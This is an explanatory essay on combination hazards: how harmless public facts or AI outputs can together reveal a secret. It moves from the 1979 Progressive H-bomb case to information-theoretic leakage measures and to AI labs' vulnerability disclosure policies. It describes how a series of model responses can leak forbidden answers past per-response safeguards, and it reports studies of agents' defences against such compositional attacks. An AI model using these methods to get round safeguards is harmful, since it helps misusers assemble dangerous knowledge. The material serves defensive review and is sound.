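The best-known dispute over combining public facts began in early 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, said everything in it came from unclassified sources. *The H-Bomb Case* reports that the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told officials at a meeting that he was "incredulous" that someone with Morland's limited background could so easily find what might be the country's most important secret. The government offered to rewrite the article without the restricted material, but the magazine refused. On 9 March, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

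The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts all data on the design of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

According to Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), the government made two claims. The first claim was that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. The physicist Hans Bethe supported this in a sworn statement that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the manuscript. The second claim was that even public information could become secret when someone compiled it, if the result threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

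Only the second claim concerned combination harm. If the first was right, the article was closer to the long report with a password in it. In a sworn statement reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, scientists said that just eleven lines of the manuscript contained the bomb's basic conceptual "secret". They thought an expert panel might well find that many competent scientists could work out the secret from public documents and general physics. The magazine added that other countries already had the information or could obtain it.

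Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, barring publication while the case continued. He acknowledged the heavy legal presumption against such bans and believed this was the first of its kind in US history. He had found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He also wrote that Morland had needed enough expertise to recognise which public facts were relevant, ask the right questions and make the right guesses.

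The judge thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by avoiding dead ends. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. He doubted that the information was as easy to obtain as the magazine claimed, since only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test. He also thought the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. He was finally persuaded by what he called the "disparity of risk," since a later court could correct a mistaken ban but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

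Warren had hoped to avoid a ruling. According to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a news report from that month, he proposed that a panel from the media and the scientific community mediate over what to delete. The magazine's lawyers and editors unanimously refused, saying their right to publish was not negotiable.

The injunction lasted only months. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter, and several others threatened to. The government gave up, an appeals court vacated the injunction,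 and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November 1979.

The magazine could claim it had been proved right, because an outsider had worked out the secret from open sources, Argonne's physicists could point to where it was in print, and the government's effort to suppress the article had spread the information further. The government could reply that the only judge to weigh the evidence had found important concepts missing from public sources. It could also argue that Hansen wrote after the injunction had made it obvious that there was something to find, so his letter is weak evidence that others would have found it anyway.

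No appeals court ruled on the case, so the legal question about compilations remains open. The outcome also does not show whether the article saved any country time. It shows most clearly that, in practice, banning one document achieved little once other people could publish the same information.

### The argument that it was all public

*The Progressive*'s defence is also the natural one for an AI laboratory whose system has written something alarming from published papers. Step by step, it runs as follows:

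1. Every fact in the output is already public.
2. Anyone who might misuse the output can find those facts.
3. Anyone who can find the facts can put them together.
4. Therefore the output gives nobody an ability they lacked, and publishing it adds no risk.

The first premise needs checking, because an output may contain inferences that appear in none of its sources. The second is often true of material in journals and on the open internet. The argument fails because its third premise is false. Assembling the information takes skill and time, since someone has to find the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones, discard those that are wrong and work out how the rest fit together.

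Warren gave an example from the late 1930s, when physicists in several countries were working on nuclear chain reactions. A French team's equation did not fully account for how neutrons released by one fission could cause further fissions. The point seems elementary now, but no nuclear physicist noticed the omission for about a year, even though the facts were available to specialists who were looking for the answer.

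The third premise is false because people can know all the parts of something without knowing how to combine them. For example, mathematicians can know every published axiom and rule of logic that a proof uses for a century without finding the proof. Similarly, an exploit that consists entirely of documented computer instructions can still be hard to find.

A defender of publication could narrow the third premise to the claim that anyone able to *use* the assembled output could have assembled it. This is plausible for a hydrogen bomb. A country with the industry to build one probably has good physicists too, so Morland's article might have saved it some time without giving it an ability it couldn't have acquired otherwise. But the claim is false for a working exploit, because people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" could run one but not write it. The public availability of the ingredients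 matters less as assembly becomes harder relative to use.

### When AI does the assembling

When an AI system builds an output from public sources, it has often already done the work of combining them, by choosing the sources, resolving contradictions and joining the results. NASA's version of the US rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), covers only aggregates of "pre-existing unclassified items". That description fits a table that an AI system copies from public records, but not a procedure in which the system has corrected errors and filled gaps. The reviewer should treat the corrections and the links between sources as new information and judge them in their own right.

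Quist similarly distinguished a directory, which a clerk could compile, from a technical handbook, which needs an expert to decide which data are reliable. He thought expert judgement could justify secrecy but clerical labour, however extensive, could not. For scientific work, he mentioned a Manhattan Project guideline that treated 15 person-years as a substantial effort.

AI systems make this distinction less useful. Reading 50,000 papers to find six relevant sentences may need little expertise, but few attackers could do it by hand. A reviewer should therefore count clerical labour too, and estimate how long the likely misusers would need with the tools they have. The laboratory's records of how many attempts the system made and how often it went wrong can help, but only as a rough guide, since an agent can waste a lot of computation on an easy problem.

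Readers can also use AI systems to combine public information. In a hypothetical case, a dangerous method has ten parts, all public, and a specialist would need six months to put them together. Publishing the assembled method saves an attacker those six months. If an AI assistant can do the same work in a day, publication saves only a day, and the argument that the information was already public becomes much stronger.

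Suppose instead that only nine of the ten parts are public and a laboratory is about to publish the tenth. When assembling the parts took a specialist six months, the tenth was useful to only a few people. Once an assistant can assemble them in a day, the tenth is useful to anyone with access to the assistant. Faster assembly therefore makes withholding the whole less valuable and withholding a missing part more valuable. Quist's advice to assume an expert reader who knows everything already released was demanding in 1992, but a reader with a capable model is becoming much like that expert.

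A laboratory could test how easy assembly has become by running its own version of Operation Mosaic. It would give a widely available model the public material, without the new output, and see whether the model produced the dangerous result. Naming that result in the request may give away the hardest part. In Warren's account, Morland had to know what to ask. The laboratory should therefore run the test both with and without naming the result. It should repeat the test as models improve, because a failure shows only that the model tested could not do the task at the time. It should also try models that people can run on their own computers, because a refusal by a company's chatbot does not show that the task is difficult.

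It is unclear how many AI laboratories or evaluators have a written rule on aggregation. RAND's Living Framework, by Atanda and colleagues, comes close in one respect, because it has researchers say whether a project might "amplify" existing information hazards. A careful team could use that question to raise combinations with earlier work. But the review covers one project at a time, so it is not designed to catch a hazard that arises across several. A laboratory writing its own rule could start with the questions in section 1.7(e) and add a question the order leaves out, about how soon the likely readers could make the same connection themselves.

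## Measuring what a series of outputs gives away

A reviewer who approves outputs one at a time can reveal a secret without ever approving an item that contains it. The smallest example uses three bits. The secret bit is 1 if a company will close a factory and 0 if it will keep the factory open. Someone tosses a coin to choose the first published bit, then makes the second match the first if the secret is 0 and differ from it if the secret is 1. The secret is then the exclusive-or of the two published bits.

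| Secret | First published bit | Second published bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (open) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (close) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (close) | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the factory is as likely to close as to stay open, so that all four rows are equally likely. If the first bit is 0, one of the two remaining rows has the factory open and the other has it closed, so the reader has learned nothing about the secret. The second bit alone is just as useless, but a reader with both bits knows the secret. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats this as the standard example of synergistic information, which several items provide together but none provides alone.

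Checking every pair of items would catch this case but not harder ones. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret so that any *k* pieces reveal it and any *k* − 1 pieces reveal nothing. If *k* is 10, a reviewer could examine every group of nine pieces and find no problem. Forty items form about a trillion possible groups, too many to check separately. But a reader can always ignore some of the items, so the full set reveals at least as much as any part of it. The reviewer therefore only needs to determine what the full set reveals, although that may be hard.

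### The chain rule

Mutual information measures how much one thing tells a reader about another. For a secret S and an item X, it is written I(S; X) and equals the reader's uncertainty about S before seeing X, minus the average uncertainty afterwards. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The chain rule for two items is:

**I(S; X₁, X₂) = I(S; X₁) + I(S; X₂ | X₁)**

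The vertical bar means "given". In words, two items together reveal what the first reveals, plus what the second reveals to a reader who already has the first. In the factory example, the sum is 0 + 1 = 1 bit. For a series of *n* items, the rule becomes:

**I(S; X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ I(S; Xᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁)**

Someone who reviews each item separately estimates I(S; X₂) instead of I(S; X₂ | X₁). They will miss the factory secret, and they may also withhold a document that only repeats what an earlier one revealed. A reviewer should judge each new item given everything already out, as when assessing marginal risk.

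The order of release also matters. Either of the two factory bits is harmless if released first, but the other then gives away the whole secret. A laboratory that expects to publish a series should consider the whole series before releasing the first item, because that release may force it to withhold a later item that it needs to publish.

The chain rule gives exact figures only when someone can state the secret and the relevant probabilities, which few reviewers could do for a long proof or a laboratory procedure. It also measures information rather than harm. One bit telling a burglar whether anyone is at home matters more than a thousand bits describing the furniture. A person reading for meaning will also miss some leaks. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to state a secret, its harmless outputs carry measurable information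 about the secret.

### Differential privacy

In the factory example, each published bit leaks nothing by itself, so even the strictest limit on single items would not have protected the secret. Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed for databases about people, guarantees limits on what each release leaks that add up to a limit on what they leak together.

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) illustrates the problem it addresses with the example of an employer that pays for health care and receives a regularly updated count of employees in treatment for cancer. The count alone doesn't reveal who is in treatment. But if it rises on the day an employee takes off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess that this employee is being treated for cancer.

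Differential privacy hides such changes behind random noise. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, define it by comparing two databases, x and y, that differ only in whether they include one person's record. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible results:

**Pr[M(x) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ R]**

Any result is almost as likely without the person's record as with it, so a release can change a reader's odds about that record by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection.

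Social scientists were using a similar method long before anyone wrote this definition. To ask about illegal behaviour, they have each participant toss a coin in private. On tails, the participant answers truthfully. On heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Guilty participants say "yes" three-quarters of the time and innocent ones a quarter of the time, so a "yes" triples the odds of guilt. The researchers can't be sure about any individual, but they can estimate the guilty share of the group by doubling the proportion of "yes" answers and subtracting one half. The protection weakens when the question is repeated. If someone answers "yes" ten times in a row, with new tosses each time, the odds of guilt rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

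As a general rule, the epsilons add up. Suppose an organisation publishes 20 statistics with independent noise, each with an ε of 0.1. One release can change the odds by a factor of at most e^0.1, about 1.105. The probability of the whole series is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the series can change the odds by a factor of at most (e^0.1)^20, which is e², or about 7.4. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the database included a certain patient could become 88% sure after the series, compared with 52.5% after one release. A reader who started at 1% could reach about 7% after the series.

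Steinke shows that nobody can improve this limit without further assumptions. He also shows that the worst case is rare. In his example, it occurs only if the noise is positive in every release, which happens about once in a million times for 20 releases. Versions of differential privacy that permit a tiny chance of failure can therefore set tighter limits for long series.

The protection makes the statistics less useful. With the standard method, the noise added to a count has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. If 20 counts share a total ε of 0.1, each gets 0.005 and the standard deviation rises to about 283. A count of 300 patients is still informative when the standard deviation is 14, but almost worthless when it is 283. The organisation can publish fewer counts, accept weaker protection or accept the noise.

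The same conflict arises with other methods. Dwork and Roth write that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" destroy privacy whatever technique is used. *AuditLock* (2026) illustrates this by simulating queries that each return a limited amount of information about 400 private rows of data. No run had recovered the hidden data exactly after 200 queries, but half had after 360 and all had after 400.

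According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, although a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to compare. But the technique would not make most hazardous AI outputs safe to publish. Dwork and Roth prove that any useful privacy guarantee that holds whatever else a reader knows requires randomness. Some random error is acceptable in a patient count, but it would invalidate a proof and probably stop an exploit from running.

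Differential privacy also protects facts about individuals but not general facts. In Dwork and Roth's example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises a smoker's premiums. They don't count this as a privacy breach, because the insurer would have learned the same thing if that smoker had stayed out of the study. A dangerous laboratory method is also a general fact, so adding noise to individual records would not hide it. Reviewers can still set a limit for a whole series and count each release against it, as differential privacy does, though they would have to use judgement to estimate how much each release gives away.

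### Why checking combinations is hard

Instead of adding noise to its answers, an organisation could give exact answers and refuse any that, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a secret. One problem Dwork and Roth identify is that a refusal can itself reveal the secret. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a private value of 0 or 1, and someone asks for the sum. A sum of 1 doesn't show which of them has the 1, but a sum of 0 or 2 reveals both values. If the organisation refuses only when the sum would reveal both, the questioner can infer from a refusal that Ann and Ben have the same value. The organisation could avoid this by refusing whenever *any* possible answer would be revealing, but it would then refuse many harmless requests.

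The other problem is the amount of computation required. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) describes a result by Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan about databases like Ann and Ben's. Deciding whether a set of exact sums over different groups of people determines anyone's value is coNP-complete. A program that could do this quickly in every case could also be used to solve a huge class of other problems quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

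How hard the questions are to check depends on their type. Exclusive-or questions are easy to check even in large numbers, because a computer can treat them like linear equations. Jonsson and Krokhin show that questions about only the highest value in a group, or only the lowest, are also easy, but a mixture of the two is hard. Dwork and Roth add that if people can ask sufficiently complex questions, there may be no procedure that can always recognise a dangerous pair.

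These are worst-case results, and software can still find many dangerous combinations. But a laboratory should not expect a program that can quickly certify any set of outputs as safe. Reports and designs are even harder to check than tables of numbers, because nobody has an exact list of what each sentence implies.

### Leakage from a language model

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, applied this kind of accounting to language models. They start with a forbidden question and a reader who has some degree of belief, *p*, in the correct answer. After the reader has seen the model's responses, that belief becomes *p′*. They define the leakage as:

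**Leakage = p′ × log(p′ / p)**

The logarithm measures the proportional growth in a reader's belief, and multiplying by *p′* gives more weight to readers who end up confident. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the leakage is 100 times greater in the first case. This weighting seems right for a safety measure, since a reader who gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9% is unlikely to act on it.

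Glukhov and colleagues judge a safeguard by its average leakage over the responses the model might give. They count only growing belief in forbidden answers. Mutual information would also include a reader's growing confidence in a harmless answer, which a developer has no reason to prevent. A safeguard meets the limit ε for *k* interactions if the average leakage stays within ε for any *k* questions asked by any reader in a specified group.

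Testing every set of *k* questions is impractical, so they prove a bound for a safeguard that limits each response separately to ε:

**Total leakage ≤ kε + a term for dependence between the responses**

With 20 questions and a limit of 0.1 each, *k*ε is 2. This is the same sum as in differential privacy, but here it limits average leakage rather than the largest change in the odds. The dependence term disappears if, for example, the responses are independent once the answer to the forbidden question is fixed. In the factory example, *k*ε is zero and the entire bit of leakage comes from dependence. A developer who has measured only single responses therefore can't promise a limit on the total without showing that the dependence is small.

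Glukhov and colleagues then calculate how much less useful a safeguard makes the model for honest users. Their simplest design sometimes returns the model's real response and otherwise a blank. If the worst question would leak 0.5 on average and the limit is 0.1, the system can return the real response only one time in five. An honest user whose question falls under the safeguard gets a fifth of the usual benefit. If 20 questions have to share that limit of 0.1, each gets 0.005, and the system can return the real response only one time in a hundred.

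A cleverer safeguard might do better, but they prove a ceiling for any design that limits each response to ε:

**What an honest user learns ≤ ε + what the forbidden answer would leave unknown + what the response teaches about permitted answers**

The middle term is how uncertain someone who knew the forbidden answer would still be about the honest user's question. It is large for a person asking about tax law and small for a vaccine researcher whose question is nearly the same as a weapon-maker's. The researcher therefore loses the most. The theorem sets only an upper limit, so it does not guarantee a useful answer to the tax question.

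These results concern people who question a model, but a reviewer could treat a series of published outputs as the model's responses. The hard part would be listing the forbidden questions in advance and estimating what readers already believe. Publication has a similar ceiling, since redacting a document enough to hide a method will often ruin it for researchers who need nearly the same information.

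### Measured defences

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether AI agents could recognise harmful combinations. They wrote 119 scenarios in which several agents each held a table of harmless data. In one scenario, separate agents held customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. Together, the tables showed that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one. Other combinations were harmless and useful, so an agent that refused everything would also score badly.

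For each defence, the table below gives the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed completely, followed by the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Reasoning with a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
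| The same, with the agent's own query history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Several votes by one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Votes by all agents, with shared histories | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

GPT-5 blocked 92.1% of sensitive scenarios when it had the query history and 75.9% when it didn't, and the history barely worsened its handling of harmless requests. Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with the history. Keeping a record of earlier releases therefore helps only if the reviewer can work out what they imply together. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones may make better use of a history.

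The defence in which all the agents shared their histories let more harmless requests succeed than most of the other strong defences. It also let any one agent veto a response, so the results do not show how much of the benefit came from sharing. One Qwen agent voting several times, with no shared history, blocked more of the sensitive scenarios but also more of the harmless ones.

Patil and colleagues also counted how often a defence both blocked the sensitive request in a matched pair and allowed the harmless one. The best result was 61.8%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with shared histories. The questioner had an unusually easy task, because the researchers gave it a correct plan for combining the data. The defenders had an advantage too, since most of the defences included a list of the sensitive combinations, which a reviewer of new scientific work often lacks.

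### What to review together

How much a reviewer can catch depends on the unit of review, meaning how much material they consider together. In an invented example, a museum's AI agent plans a treasure hunt and leaves a 40-step transcript. The museum wants to send the transcript to registered visitors before the hunt without revealing where the prize is. In step 9, the agent decides to reuse last year's hiding place. This step is harmless by itself because it does not say where that was, but a visitor who learns the location from another source can go straight to the prize.

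| Unit of review | Where last year's hiding place could appear without the reviewer noticing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Step: each of the 40 steps alone | Step 31 of the same transcript | 40 short checks, which several people can share |
| Document: the whole transcript | The agent's shopping list for the same hunt, which the museum sends out separately | One reviewer has to read all 40 steps and remember them |
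| Series: everything from this year's hunt | A reply from the museum's chatbot to a visitor who asked about last year | Staff have to record every release and compare each new one with the rest |
| Account: everything one visitor has received | A reply to that visitor's friend, who has a separate account | The museum has to identify visitors and store their histories |
| Whole public record: everything anyone has published | The memory of last year's winner | The search never ends, and each new publication can change the result |

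Reviewing each step separately suits content that is dangerous by itself, such as a password, but not harm that arises from combining steps. For a 40-step transcript, reviewing the whole document is a sensible minimum. For the longest agent records, a laboratory would have to rely on a model that it has tested for the ability to connect distant steps.

A reviewer short of time who concentrates on the beginning of a series could miss later disclosures. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured disclosures of protected values over 20 turns in 970 records of agents at work. In the channels it classed as behavioural, the average number of values disclosed per record rose from 0.020 after one turn to 0.321 after 20. About two-thirds of the 311 disclosures had happened by the third turn, and the paper found no evidence of a steady build-up. But 69 came after the tenth turn, so a reviewer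 who stopped there would have missed more than a fifth. The study also counted values that agents disclosed, not secrets that a reader could infer by combining harmless steps. It therefore gives little reason to expect that a later step such as step 31 would be safe to skip.

Account review is most useful for chat services and managed access, where the provider knows who has received what. Individual histories matter much less once a document is public. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) names two main weaknesses of restricting database queries by history: tracking past queries takes computing power, and several people can pool their answers. The museum could guard against pooling by assuming that all visitors know whatever it tells one of them, but it would then have to refuse more requests, including some from people who have never shared anything.

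By the chain rule, the right comparison is the whole public record, since readers can use all of it. Nobody can review it all, but the museum's reviewer can ask of each step which missing fact would make it dangerous. For step 9 that fact is last year's hiding place, so the reviewer can search the record for just that. This works only if the reviewer has thought of the secret and can name the missing fact, which is much easier for a treasure hunt than for a new biological design.

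As with the burglar's three facts, the museum has to choose the right item to cut. Deleting step 31 does little, because visitors can still find last year's hiding place elsewhere. It does better to delete step 9 and any later mention of the decision, since then even last year's winner can only guess.

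## Software flaws found by AI and release after a repair

A software flaw can often be fixed with a patch, a corrected version of the program, and the flaw's details become less dangerous as users install the patch. Suppose that 100,000 servers run a program with a serious flaw, and that half of the servers still at risk install the patch every ten days. Publishing the details on the day of the patch would expose all 100,000 servers, while publishing 30 days later would expose 12,500 and make researchers who want to learn from the flaw wait only a month. Delay helps far less with a mathematical weakness that no patch can fix.

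This is the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells the people who can repair a flaw and publishes the details after an agreed time. The finder usually sets a deadline too. Silvanovich (2026) says in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set its deadlines to encourage faster repairs and to give companies time to deliver them.

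### From candidate to publication

Anthropic has published the most detail about how it handles flaws that AI finds. The process starts with a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude has produced and no one has yet checked.

Anthropic passes many candidate flaws to one of six outside security firms. The firm tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether the flaw is real, rates its severity and writes a report. By November 2026 the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers, the people who look after the software, are unlikely to fix. Maintainers can be harder to convince. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) describes five findings that Mythos Preview reported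 in curl, a common tool for transferring data. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

Anthropic then sends the maintainers a private report, with a suggested patch if it has one. At that point it counts the flaw as disclosed, although the public still doesn't know about it. It counts the flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix after receiving the report, whether or not users have installed the fix. Anthropic then usually waits for users to update before publishing the full technical details.

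Some reports go straight to the maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers have asked for unchecked findings.

### Anthropic's deadlines

In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines for flaws that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027. Earlier reports keep the old 90-day deadline.

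| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Target when attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| Time before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator if the maintainers do not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Usual wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

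Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes these timelines as targets and allows many exceptions. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic can shorten the wait after a patch if the details are already public or would help defenders stop an attack, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to install. If many projects share the same kind of flaw, Anthropic aims to help all of them before publishing. For critical infrastructure and flaws in internet standards, it will agree on a separate timetable.

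Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic has not given a deadline for findings that no human has reviewed.

The policy is also unclear about what Anthropic publishes at each point. Anthropic aims to share details at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is sooner, but it usually holds back full technical details for 30 days after a patch. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complained of "mixed messages" in the old policy, which had the same two rules. Most likely, a limited notice comes first and a full explanation later. It is less clear how much Anthropic would publish about a flaw still unpatched at the deadline, but it could be a lot, because the records it opens on its public ledger at that point have fields for technical details and steps to reproduce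 the flaw.

The following invented example concerns a high-severity flaw in a program that opens image files.

| Date in 2027 | Days since report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | – | Claude produces the candidate |
| 15 February | – | A security firm confirms the flaw and rates it high |
| 1 March | 0 | Anthropic sends the private report |
| 8 March | 7 | The maintainers reply, so Anthropic does not need a coordinator |
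| 29 March | 28 | The maintainers ask for more time, and Anthropic gives them 14 days beyond the deadline of 31 March |
| 9 April | 39 | The maintainers release a patch, five days before the new deadline |
| 9 May | 69 | Anthropic publishes the full technical details |

If the maintainers had missed the new deadline of 14 April, Anthropic would have aimed to publish while every user was still at risk. If attackers had started using the flaw on 10 March, the target would have moved to 17 March. Under the old policy, the maintainers would have had until 30 May without an extension.

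Anthropic's deadlines limit how long a maintainer can take, but no fixed deadline covers the four weeks between identifying the candidate flaw and reporting it. Anthropic says only that it aims to notify maintainers as soon as possible.

### OpenAI and Google

Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every report of a flaw found by an automated system, and OpenAI sends the report privately. OpenAI has no fixed deadline for publication and usually publishes only if the maintainers agree. It may publish without their agreement if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the maintainers cannot be reached or have not acted diligently, or the law requires it. It can also inform government agencies that handle security warnings.

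In the image-file example, OpenAI could wait as long as the maintainers were making a reasonable effort. This allows time for a difficult repair, but maintainers cannot predict when OpenAI will stop waiting, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has followed its policy.

According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. PHP's maintainers led the repairs, while companies including Cloudflare prepared other protections before the announcement. The work took about two months. OpenAI then drew up a five-stage plan based on the case. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, the plan lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

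Google's Project Zero, by contrast, has removed most of the judgement from its policy. Since 13 November 2026 its rule has been to publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The main exceptions are flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that others have made public and cases where the software company asks for earlier publication. Silvanovich says the team will still make other exceptions in rare cases, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

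Project Zero would publish the image-file flaw on 30 April, 21 days after the patch. If the patch had come out on 29 April, users would have had one day to install it before publication. The old policy gave them up to 30 extra days, but Silvanovich argues that this wait no longer achieves much. Attackers can use AI models to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out almost immediately what the patch fixed. She calls it a "reasonable, though imperfect" assumption that they can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch comes out.

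If she is right, the 30-day wait in the server example protects far fewer than 87,500 servers, because capable attackers learn about the flaw from the patch. Anthropic's wait would then mainly delay less capable attackers, along with defenders who want the details. Neither company has published figures on how many attacks such a wait prevents.

The team also wanted simpler rules because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it often had to exchange several messages with a company to agree on whether a single flaw was fixed.

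Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Google's Project Zero names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Anthropic's ledger does not name the affected project until the disclosure window closes. Naming the product early lets users prepare, but it also shows attackers where to search.

### Where the queue forms

Anthropic's dashboard shows how many flaws have reached each stage. The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Garrity's analysis, and the dashboard's text at the time, which Anthropic has since updated.

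| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| of which after expert review | 467 | 1,862 |
| of which without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Disclosed flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Disclosed flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of disclosed flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%. But the number without a known patch tripled, because Anthropic was sending about 21 reports a day and learning of about three patches a day. The true increase in reports may be larger, since Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November.

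The first backlog forms before flaws are reported. About 28,000 candidate flaws had neither been reviewed by a firm nor sent directly to maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates or had already been reported by others, but Anthropic says it is also holding many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

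A second queue consists of reports waiting for maintainers to respond or release a patch. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, and most of those flaws still had no known patch. Some reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. The dashboard does not measure a third queue, the users who have not installed a patch.

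Outsiders cannot fully check these figures. About five months after the project began, Garrity found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed.

The new deadlines cover only findings that a human has reviewed. According to the dashboard, 63% of the reports so far skipped the outside firms' check, and Anthropic has not said how many of those a person at the company reviewed. If few were, the deadlines would apply to only a minority of similar reports in future.

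### The argument over shorter deadlines

Anthropic and Google both shortened their deadlines because they expect other people to find the same flaws. If attackers have a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw in any month, they have about a 14% chance of finding it within three months. If AI models raise the monthly chance to 25%, attackers have a 58% chance of finding the flaw within three months, compared with 25% within one.

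The security company Wiz independently found the same PHP flaws whose disclosure OpenAI had helped to coordinate. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These cases show that other defenders find the same flaws, but not how often attackers do. They also suggest that part of the problem is how long Anthropic takes to report flaws, which a shorter deadline for maintainers would not reduce. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at the pace it had kept until then.

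A shorter deadline reduces the risk from rediscovery only if it speeds up the repair. If maintainers need 80 days whatever the deadline, publishing on day 30 gives every attacker the details 50 days before the repair. The dispute is therefore largely about whether maintainers could work faster.

Some companies can patch flaws quickly. Anthropic reported in May that companies using its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But those companies were fixing their own code, while volunteers maintain much open-source software. Anthropic also said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average can only include patched flaws, and at the time maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported.

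Several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were also receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) describes how even Google, in October, paused a scheme that paid people for finding flaws in open-source software because of a flood of AI submissions.

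The companies that Project Zero consulted raised two further objections. A strict deadline could make them fix flaws that Project Zero had reported before worse ones that someone else had reported, and a company that saw no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Google responded by spreading the change over 14 months.

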